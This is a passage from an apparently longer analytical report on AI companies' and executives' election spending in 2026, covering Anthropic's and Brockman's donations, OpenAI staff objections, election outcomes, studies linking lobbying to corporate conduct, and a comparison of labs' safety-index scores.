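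A nonprofit can fully comply with a donor's condition that a gift not be spent on elections and still end up with more money for elections. Suppose it has $20 million that it may spend on anything, and plans to put half into policy advertising and half into elections. A new donor gives $10 million for policy advertising only. The nonprofit can use the gift for the planned advertising and move its own $10 million to elections, doubling its election budget. A restricted gift can free no more than the group would otherwise have spent on the permitted purpose, so this gift would free nothing if the nonprofit had planned no policy advertising.

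Nobody outside Public First Action knows what it would have spent on public education without Anthropic. At the end of June it claimed to have raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. By the end of September it had passed about $23 million to its two party arms, about 80% of what the arms had received. Its other donors' money could have covered that $23 million.

If the group kept Anthropic's condition, the $23 million came from people whom the public cannot identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* made this point in the spring, when it could trace at least $5.5 million to undisclosed donors. Transformer asked Public First Action what share of its contributions could go to elections, and the group did not say. Public First Action campaigns for transparency from AI companies, so it is fair to expect more disclosure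 from it. Leading the Future discloses more about its campaign money than Public First does, although its nonprofit is just as opaque.

Tax law also links the group's spending on public education to its spending on elections. A social welfare nonprofit may not make elections its main activity, and a common rule of thumb is to keep election spending below half of the total. Under that rule, each dollar of Anthropic's money spent on public education lets the group spend up to a dollar more on elections, if it can raise that dollar elsewhere.

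The $63 million the group says it spent on the midterms may also include some of Anthropic's money. If the group counted policy advertising that ran during the campaign, it could have included that money without breaking the condition, but the figure would then overstate what it spent on candidates.

The condition still keeps Anthropic from paying directly for an attack on a politician, which Meta has not promised to avoid. It also makes the gifts weaker evidence about which politicians Anthropic wants in Congress. Amodei's personal $1 million gift carried no such restriction and went to the super PACs, as did his employees' gifts.

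### The November results

By Bloomberg's count, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, as did 10 of the 17 Public First backed. Two of Leading the Future's races, including the Mississippi Senate race, were still undecided, so its total could rise to 43.

Those percentages, 85% and 59%, are poor measures of influence. A committee that backs 40 candidates who are certain to win and eight who have an even chance can expect 44 winners even if its advertisements change no votes. According to the WIRED report, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races.

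Leading the Future concentrated on primaries. It told TechCrunch that money has more effect there, because it can make a candidate's name known and shape their approach to AI policy. But it also spent heavily on primaries that were not close. In Texas, where a primary goes to a run-off if no candidate wins a majority, American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on another Republican, and both won outright, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. Backing a likely winner makes sense if the aim is to be on good terms with a future member of Congress.

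Its largest spending on a competitive race was the approximately $5 million that American Mission and Building the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also backed losing Republicans in Montana and North Carolina. Candidates backed by Defending Our Values lost too, including Scott Singer in Florida, who was beaten by a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primary.

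Republicans did badly in general, so anyone backing them, on either side of the AI dispute, could expect to lose some races. Opposition to data centres made the results worse. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes it as a factor in several key races, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local or state ballot measures. People who object to a data centre may be thinking of their electricity bill rather than biological weapons, so these votes are only indirect support for laws like SB 53. Still, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

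Several winners are not reliable allies of the people who paid to elect them. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails" and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids". Donalds supported state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI Act, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told Bloomberg that members would be "much more frightened" of voters on this issue than of pro-AI spending.

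Donors can still influence Congress after a bad election because, as Bloomberg noted, stopping a bill is much easier than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, similarly said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A federal law that overrides state rules would also need those votes. If Congress deadlocks, the labs avoid a strict federal law, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 remain in force and Leading the Future doesn't get the national framework it says it wants.

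### What the money adds to the letters

The size of a payment gives some idea of how much the donor cares about the outcome. Leading the Future spent more than a fifth of its reported federal money on defeating one candidate. It spent less than $50,000 against anyone else, of either party. Public First spent about $1.4 million against three Republicans, around 5% of its total.

This is some evidence that the network wanted to punish a legislator for writing a frontier-safety law. It is weaker evidence that the network punishes every such legislator, since it reported no spending against Wiener, who had a longer record of AI bills. The network may have thought he would win anyway, or the reaction to the Bores campaign may have discouraged a second attempt.

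Spending in support of candidates is harder to interpret. Some recipients hold views that suit the donors. Andy Barr, who ran for the Senate in Kentucky, told a newspaper that he wanted federal law to block state AI regulation, and Julia Letlow in Louisiana opposed "heavy-handed" rules. Many others had little record on AI. Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma, received support from both networks, so at least one of them backed him for some reason other than a firm position on AI regulation. A donor who wants access has reason to support a likely winner regardless of the candidate's views.

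Unlike a letter, a payment also comes without stated reasons that readers can check against a bill. The $8.2 million of advertising against Bores could reflect opposition to the RAISE Act's 72-hour reporting deadline or to any regulation at all.

The donors also had other reasons to spend. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the cycle and that the Brockmans gave $50 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent more than $445 million by Bloomberg's count, several times as much as either AI network. A gift that large to one party could be about taxes, immigration or government contracts, so it is poor evidence of what Musk thinks about AI safety.

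Apart from Meta's spending, most of the disclosed election money came from individuals and investors, not from the labs. OpenAI says that Leading the Future, a network its president helped fund, does not speak for it. OpenAI published its support for the RAISE Act on 3 June 2026, and later that month the network succeeded in keeping the Act's author out of Congress.

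## Whether the money speaks for the labs

Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores can count against OpenAI only if OpenAI had some part in it. Anthropic gave company money to one of the two competing networks, on condition that none of it went to elections. On OpenAI's side, the known donors were its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Some press accounts nonetheless assume that OpenAI was involved. Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections* quotes the New York Times calling the contest between the networks "effectively a proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI.

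### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that, as of 1 June, the company had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political action committee. The company said its staff could give money or advice in a personal capacity, speaking only for themselves, and that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future on that basis. It wrote that it neither directed the network nor had "visibility into their operations", and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

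Federal records support the part about money. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*, they show that in 2025 the Brockmans each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future and the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Other OpenAI leaders gave very little. Sam Altman's largest gifts that year were $7,000 to a committee supporting Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and $6,600 to the state's Democratic Party. It would be hard to believe that the executives had acted privately if several had made large gifts to the same network, but Brockman seems to have been the only one who did.

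Brockman has defended his giving in similar terms. On 28 May he denied that OpenAI was funding Leading the Future and said the money was his and his wife's. In an interview that month he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. He had earlier explained his gifts to Trump's super PAC to WIRED. According to a hostile Gizmodo article, *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, he regards himself as an apolitical founder who wants the government to support AI while the technology is getting bad press.

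That explanation does not separate his interests from OpenAI's, since the president of an AI company would want government support for AI for the company's sake too. Bruce Freed runs the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending. He told Inc. that boards should consider the damage to a company's reputation when an executive's political giving overlaps with its regulatory interests. But OpenAI may have had little power to stop Brockman, because California law bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities. His giving therefore does not show that OpenAI approved.

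### Chris Lehane and the founding of Leading the Future

Another OpenAI executive, global affairs chief Chris Lehane, was in a group that advised on setting up Leading the Future, its partisan super PACs and its nonprofit, Build American AI. Lehane also wrote OpenAI's 2025 letter about SB 53. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* also reports that people in AI policy circles believe he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked, but that is weak confirmation, because press offices often ignore questions they dislike even when the claim is false.

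OpenAI replied that the people setting up the network had consulted Lehane in 2025, but that he no longer had any part in it. Lehane told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". Both answers are compatible with OpenAI's June statement, which used the present tense to say that the company "does not direct" the network. But OpenAI left out that the head of its own lobbying had helped to design the network, which most readers would have wanted to know. An OpenAI spokesperson had also said earlier that the company had "not provided funding or any support to" the network. This is harder to defend, because although Brockman can give away his own money without involving his employer, OpenAI pays Lehane for his advice on political strategy.

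Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, described a closer relationship. In May he told Transformer by text message that four separate entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt, rather than with him. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

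Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, whose money went to Leading the Future, which funded Build American AI. This would reconcile his first message with the denials but would not explain the "say". He had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing link to a donor, but he knew about the donors' influence only secondhand. Build American AI does not publish its donors, so outsiders cannot settle the question from filings.

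The network's positions also moved towards OpenAI's in the spring of 2026. In 2025, Build American AI and Leading the Future had run a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. Build American AI then endorsed Illinois's SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act while its affiliate was spending millions to defeat the Act's co-author. The American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both laws, so Leading the Future was moving away from Andreessen Horowitz, its other main source of money.

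OpenAI's influence could explain this, but so could a wish to join the winning side. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after the legislature had passed it, when it had nothing to lose by doing so. Even then, on 28 May, it criticised the requirement for outside audits, the main way SB 315 is stricter than SB 53.

OpenAI's June statement also asked advocacy groups not to fake grassroots support (astroturfing). Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous fake accounts on X, which the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed. Brockman was far removed from the contractor's decisions, so the episode is weak evidence about his character, but it does show how little control a large donor may have over what his money helps pay for.

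### The dispute among OpenAI's staff

Some of the sharpest objections came from OpenAI's own employees. One employee told Transformer that colleagues had complained to the global affairs team about some of the company's policy positions and its links to Leading the Future. At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Lehane to clarify the relationship.

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) continues the story in Semafor, using internal OpenAI Slack messages. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed for employees the statement OpenAI published that day. A summary of Semafor's report in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), says that staff had warned managers that the super PAC was hurting OpenAI's reputation and might drive talented people to Anthropic. Managers acknowledged the damage to its reputation.

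The statement pleased some of the critics. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was glad to have something to show congressional staff. This suggests that people in Washington had been treating the network's views as OpenAI's, whatever its leaders intended.

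About ten days later Brockman wrote to the staff himself. Leading the Future (LTF) had announced that he and his wife would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company," he wrote in the message, which the New York Times obtained and Stan (2026) quotes in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. He added that it had become a distraction for people there. The couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

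This is better evidence than most leaks, because the words are Brockman's and his representative declined to comment when the Times asked about them. But whoever passed the messages on chose which ones reporters saw, and Brockman may have been trying to calm unhappy colleagues, so "distraction" may be only the most tactful of his reasons. The account of the May meeting comes from one unnamed person, and Lehane's answers to the staff are not on record. Leaks also come mostly from places where people are unhappy. No comparable messages have emerged about Meta's super PACs, which might mean that its staff did not object or only that they did not talk to reporters.

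### How much the staff achieved

Lovely's title credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down, but the dates make that less clear. Leading the Future had told the Times that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not arrived by the end of March, several weeks before the May meeting. Brockman may already have been losing interest, or staff may have been complaining since the winter. There was also outside pressure. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that "the pressure is working" and credited progressives with making the network toxic, according to Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*. Guardrails Alliance credited people inside and outside the company. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, which gives any company a reason to avoid embarrassment.

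So the staff were probably one cause among several, though Brockman mentioned no other in the message. They may have had more effect on OpenAI's own lobbying. Employees expressed disappointment that OpenAI supported SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have shielded labs from liability, and in the following weeks the company dropped its support and endorsed SB 315 instead. Transformer reports this sequence but does not show that the complaints caused the change.

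Brockman's reversal on the super PAC cost OpenAI nothing, because the money was his own. Leading the Future lost little, because it kept the first $25 million and finished the midterms with money to spare. Brockman made no public announcement, so until the Times reported the message on 30 September, a member of Congress could reasonably have believed that the whole $50 million was coming. The reversal therefore did more to calm OpenAI's staff than to reassure the politicians whom the money might have frightened.

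The staff's objection also depended on a binding rule, the federal law that requires super PACs to name their donors. If the Brockmans had given the $25 million to a nonprofit such as Build American AI, the gift might never have become public. Employees could restrain a leader after the law had exposed what he did, so the case supports disclosure laws and gives little reason to rely on employees instead.

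Some employees then spent their own money. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance by July. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it. He also gave $200,000 to another super PAC supporting Bores, and $28,000 directly to Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Three colleagues, including Wolfe, gave Guardrails $5,000 each. The total is therefore evidence of one person's strong conviction and milder support from a few others. Transformer also counted about $220,000 in direct gifts to the same three candidates from people who listed OpenAI as their employer, which shows somewhat broader interest.

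Cerón Uribe told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. He has seen from the inside how a lab regulates itself, and he was willing to pay a large sum to replace that with binding rules. This is a costly signal in the sense used earlier, and evidence of how one informed employee rates his employer's voluntary commitments. Former employees had made the same judgement in their 2024 letter on SB 1047, but only after leaving.

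Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, took a kinder view. She told Inc. that the gifts suggested OpenAI employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their ...". OpenAI had subpoenaed her group the year before, so she had no reason to flatter it.

That freedom seems to be narrower when technical secrets are involved. By early October OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal design to an outside safety researcher. Its security officers examined their phones and found that some had set their chats with that person to disappear. OpenAI said it had fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, "not for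 raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

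A company may fairly protect its designs, and neither side has published enough for outsiders to judge who is right. The case still matters here because information showing that a model is dangerous is usually confidential. Employees who dislike a donation can read about it in a public filing and complain to a reporter without revealing secrets, but those who think a model is dangerous may have to break a confidentiality rule to tell an outsider anything useful. The dispute over Leading the Future therefore shows little about whether staff could stop an unsafe release.

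### Altman on political money

Altman has said he has no plans to give to candidates in 2026. Two days after OpenAI published its June statement, he told reporters at the Capitol he would love to see money out of politics. But *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that he also sympathised with those who had promised to spend. "You can't hold us to a different standard than all of our competitors," he said, and if they used money to gang up on OpenAI, "we have to be able to fight back".

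It is unclear whom he meant by "we". If Leading the Future had nothing to do with OpenAI, OpenAI had no political money to fight back with. He may have meant only that the company should be free to start giving, which the June statement had allowed for by promising to disclose any change of approach. In any case, his reasoning applies the incentive version to elections. He would accept a rule that stopped everyone from spending, but would not promise that his side would stop alone. Labs say much the same about slowing down AI development.

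Altman was more critical in October, days after the Times reported Brockman's reversal. He said the industry's spending on the midterms was clearly not working, according to InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of his interview with Politico. He thought political money would not improve the public's opinion of AI and that companies should deal with the problems that worry people. Politico also said he was trying to distance OpenAI from the Silicon Valley investors who spend heavily to block strict rules, including through Leading the Future.

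This complaint is about results, and someone could make it while believing the same spending would have been fine if it had succeeded. By October, AI was plainly unpopular. Altman also disagreed on principle, saying that people who want to go as fast as possible should be more careful where humans might lose control of AI. On lesser harms, he favoured a lighter approach than Anthropic's.

His own record is also mixed. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government, lists a $1 million gift from him to Trump's inaugural fund and a $5 million gift from Tools for Humanity, a startup he co-founded and chairs, to MAGA Inc. Neither gift came from OpenAI, so neither contradicts the company's statement.

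Kate Aronoff argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (2026) that this kind of inquiry helps technology executives, who benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. She is right that a law should not depend on how Altman feels about super PACs. But as long as the United States relies on self-custody, what the people in charge want affects everyone else's safety, and donations are one of the few clues outsiders have.

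### Which donor's choice says most

A company's own donation is the easiest to interpret because it is the company's conduct. Meta gave $65 million to super PACs that would oppose state AI bills it found onerous. That donation represents Meta's view, and the only question is which bills Meta had in mind. Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that wants rules Anthropic would have to follow. This is evidence in Anthropic's favour, but weaker than the sum suggests, because the rules would also bind its rivals and the group opposes a network that Anthropic's critics helped to fund.

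Dario Amodei's $1 million gift was personal, but he is one of the two people who make the final decision on whether Anthropic's models are safe enough, so his preferences are directly relevant to how the company would act under pressure. The gift is also consistent with what Anthropic says and does as a company, so it adds little evidence for a reader who has already considered Anthropic's support for state safety laws.

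It is harder to tell whether Brockman's gift represents OpenAI. He is not the chief executive, but The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* describes him as effectively the company's day-to-day operational leader, in charge of ChatGPT, the coding product Codex and the building of its infrastructure. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that in August 2026 he told the chief revenue officer that her time at the company was ending. Someone with that much authority presumably has a say in what OpenAI releases and when.

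The earlier method can include this uncertainty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a trustworthy company would fund a network hostile to safety laws with probability 0.1 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.3. If the company itself gives, a reader's trust falls from 50% to 25%. If the gift is purely private, it is equally likely whether or not the company is trustworthy, say with probability 0.2, and trust stays at 50%. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that an executive's gift reflects how the company decides should average the probabilities from the two cases. This gives 0.15 and 0.25, and trust falls to 37.5%. If the chance is one in five, trust falls to 45%.

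Brockman's authority at OpenAI and Lehane's role in helping to set up the network make it more likely that Brockman's money represented the company's position. It is less likely given that other executives did not join him and that OpenAI later endorsed state laws of the kind the network had campaigned to override. When Brockman gave in 2025, OpenAI was itself asking California to accept a federal agreement in place of state compliance, so his money and the company's lobbying supported similar goals. He stopped giving when the two diverged in 2026.

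A company's gift is the best evidence of its settled policy, so Meta's gift is better evidence of Meta's policy than Brockman's is of OpenAI's. But decisions made under pressure often depend on questions the policy leaves open, and the personal preferences of the people who interpret it matter most in those cases. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI had read an ambiguous passage of its own framework in the way that allowed the release. Brockman's $25 million is some evidence that one of OpenAI's most powerful executives preferred fewer legal limits in 2025, but it does not show how he would read an ambiguous test result or whether anyone would overrule him.

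## Whether lobbying predicts how a company handles risk

The likelihood ratios used so far assume that companies that handle risk well behave differently in politics from those that handle it badly. Nobody can check this directly for catastrophic AI risk, because no AI catastrophe has happened. But in other industries, regulators have measured certain harms for decades, and researchers have compared those measurements with what companies promised and lobbied for.

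### Promises in the chemical industry

King and Lenox examined Responsible Care, one of the best-known voluntary safety codes, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Academy of Management Journal, 2000). During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The industry's main American trade association responded in October 1989 by introducing Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

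The code covered more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and sent the association a yearly assessment of its own progress, signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to check. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A lab's safety framework has much the same structure, since the lab writes the tests, runs them and decides what counts as passing.

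King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

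Firms that were dirtier than their competitors joined the programme more often, as did larger and better-known ones. Members did not then improve faster than non-members. In one model they improved more slowly, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when each firm was compared only with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between firms. King and Lenox concluded that the programme probably had no positive effect on its members, and were cautious about claiming a negative one. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, and so looked dirtier than they were.

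The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among firms that had not signed the code and only about 2 among those that had. This may be because the code drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to the firms that had not signed.

IR Impact's *When corporations take credit for green deeds* (2018) reports no overall difference in emissions cuts between electric utilities that joined the Climate Challenge, a voluntary federal programme, and those that did not. It is an opinion article by researchers, one of whom helped evaluate the programme.

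Both cases test whether a voluntary promise predicts conduct, not whether lobbying does. How well their results apply to AI depends on the kind of conduct. A factory emits chemicals every day, so a year of data is good evidence of how it is run. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because they are too rare to be good evidence of a firm's performance, and a catastrophe caused by AI would be more like an accident than a year's emissions. Their result is therefore a better guide to whether labs will run the tests they promised than to which lab is most likely to cause a disaster.

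The nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another. King and Lenox cite research that found the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, and government regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it twice gave the commission its assessment of a member. In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no American agency can close them down.

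In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King concluded that effective self-regulation programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and often on third-party checks. By 2002 the chemical industry had moved in that direction, replacing its old codes and adding a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

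If King is right, a company that helps block state laws without a federal replacement weakens the threat that makes voluntary promises work, including its competitors' promises. The ten-year moratorium would have had this effect even if every company that lobbied for it had been sincere about safety.

### Lobbying and pollution

The closest test of the assumption comes from finance research. In *Environmental lobbying, innovation, and the green transition*, a 2022 working paper revised in June 2026, Kwon, Lowry and Verardo studied American public companies between 1999 and 2020. Lobbying reports don't include which side the client is on, so they inferred it from each lobbyist's personal political donations. Because Republicans and Democrats are sharply divided on the environment, they treated lobbyists who gave to Republicans as probably working against environmental rules, and those who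 gave to Democrats as probably working for them.

They compared this with each company's toxic emissions from 2012 to 2020, using the same federal inventory as King and Lenox. Companies that lobbied against environmental rules emitted about 20 to 24% more in each of the following three years. That is roughly half a million extra pounds a year for a company that would otherwise emit the sample average of 2.4 million. Republican-leaning lobbying on other subjects did not predict emissions, so the result is unlikely to reflect a company's general politics.

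Kwon and colleagues also looked at green technology patents, which many investors treat as a sign of good intentions. The patents did not predict emissions. Companies with these patents were as likely to lobby against environmental rules as for them, perhaps because they were preparing for a cleaner future while protecting their current income.

The nearest equivalent of a green patent in AI is a published safety paper. If the comparison holds, a lab's lobbying predicts what it will do in the next few years better than its safety papers do. That would support the character version's use of political evidence, but the incentive version fits better with Kwon and colleagues' finding that companies lobby to protect whatever currently earns them money. A company with dirty factories has a reason both to pollute and to oppose environmental rules, whatever its managers are like.

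Their method would also be hard to apply to AI, where the political parties are less clearly divided. Leading the Future spent heavily on candidates from both parties, and so did the network that opposed it. A lobbyist's donations would therefore be weak evidence of which side of SB 53 the lobbyist was on.

How much a company spends on lobbying predicts even less about how it handles risk. *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) compared greenhouse gas emissions with spending on climate lobbying for 1,141 firms from 2006 to 2009. The dirtiest and the cleanest firms lobbied heavily, while those in the middle lobbied least, probably because new rules would neither hurt nor help them much.

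Two American utilities show why. In 2008 Southern Company emitted 165 million tons of greenhouse gases and spent about $14 million on climate lobbying. Pacific Gas and Electric emitted about 4 million tons and spent about $27 million. Pacific Gas and Electric supported limits on carbon emissions, and in 2009 it left the US Chamber of Commerce because the Chamber opposed them. Anyone who judged the two companies by their spending alone would have ranked them the wrong way round. (Some of the emissions figures are estimates from a commercial data provider, but the gap between these two companies is too large for that to matter.)

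This U-shaped result carries over to AI fairly well, because it depends only on rules helping some firms and hurting others. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action and Meta gave $65 million to its own super PACs, both large sums for opposite purposes. But the result also supports the suspicion that Anthropic is seeking rules that favour it. A clean utility gains when the law penalises dirty ones, so it would lobby for such a law even if it cared nothing about the climate.

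### What interviews and lobbying reports miss

Research on AI companies' political influence has mostly examined how they exert it, and has not tracked what they then do with their models. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the risk of regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 described influence over academic research.

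Those counts show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often companies used it. Experts can also be wrong about private meetings they did not attend, and many of them work for organisations with a position on regulation. The study appeared in 2024, before SB 53, the moratorium and the AI super PACs, so it mainly records what informed people expected. Some of what they feared has happened since, but the study cannot show whether a company that shapes policy is also careless with its models.

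Lobbying reports omit the client's views, and they don't cover all lobbying. Companies must file federal reports only above spending thresholds, currently $16,000 a quarter for in-house lobbying and $3,500 for an outside firm, according to *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026). That study, which is not about AI, found that 185 of its 836 companies did not appear in the Senate's lobbying database between 2008 and 2025.

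The reporting thresholds matter little for a frontier lab, which spends far more. Federal reports also exclude state lobbying, which is a bigger gap. They would not include OpenAI's months of contact with Wiener's staff over SB 1047 or Lehane's letter to Newsom. A study of AI companies that used only Senate data would miss most of the conduct described in the sections on California.

### How the safety ratings are made

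A test also needs a measure of how well each company handles risk. The most recent independent one is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It rates nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then across areas.

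Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. The index lists OpenAI's letter grade as C in one place and C+ in another, so the numbers are safer to use. No company did better than a C+.

The scores have several limits. The institute could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that their official reports were true. A lab that does good work but publishes little will score badly. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before most of the year's safety failures came to light.

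The raters have political views too. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, blamed the companies' poor results in the previous edition on a lack of regulation. One of the seven experts was Sneha Revanur of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. The institute says it chose panel members without conflicts of interest. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell which areas she graded or whether her grades changed any company's score.

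The most serious problem here is that the index counts lobbying as part of safety. Two of the ten indicators in its "information sharing" area are how a company engages with safety regulation and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Comparing lobbying with these scores would therefore partly mean comparing lobbying with itself.

Leaving that area out reduces the problem. Converting the published letter grades for the other five areas into numbers gives averages of about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.3 for xAI. The companies' order does not change, so the lobbying indicator alone does not explain it. But the experts saw all the evidence, and a good or bad impression of a company's politics may have affected the grades they gave it in other areas.

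### The five labs compared

The table shows each lab's stance on binding rules beside its record on its own promises. The stances summarise earlier sections, and most of the information on promises comes from the index.

| Lab | Stance on binding rules, 2024–2026 | Conduct on its own promises, 2025–2026 | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Backed SB 53 and SB 315; opposed the moratorium | Added stricter safeguards in May 2025; dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026 | 2.66 |
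| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; sought an exemption from SB 53; backed three state laws in June 2026 | Left room to relax safeguards if competitors do; paused training and shelved a release in 2026 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Google opposed SB 1047 and reportedly lobbied for the moratorium | Widened its framework to cover manipulation and misalignment; gave up earlier commitments to pause | 2.01 |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047; reportedly lobbied for the moratorium; funded super PACs | Published a fuller framework; weakened its commitment to pause | 1.32 |
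| xAI | Musk backed SB 1047; the company sued over two other state laws | Published a framework that gives nobody clear authority to enforce it | 0.65 |

The lab that most consistently supported regulation has the highest score in the table, which gives the assumption some support. But self-custody depends most on what a lab does when keeping a promise goes against its interests, and there the labs look alike. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The four took very different positions on state laws, so those positions did not predict which of them would retreat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) inferred that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. The incentive version would predict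 that competitors with such different politics would all retreat.

Meta also complicates a simple link between lobbying and how a company handles risk. Between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, it funded super PACs meant to resist state AI laws, yet it rose from sixth place to fourth, with credit for a more detailed framework and more testing. Its safety practices could have improved for unrelated reasons, such as the change in its AI leadership, and they started from a low base.

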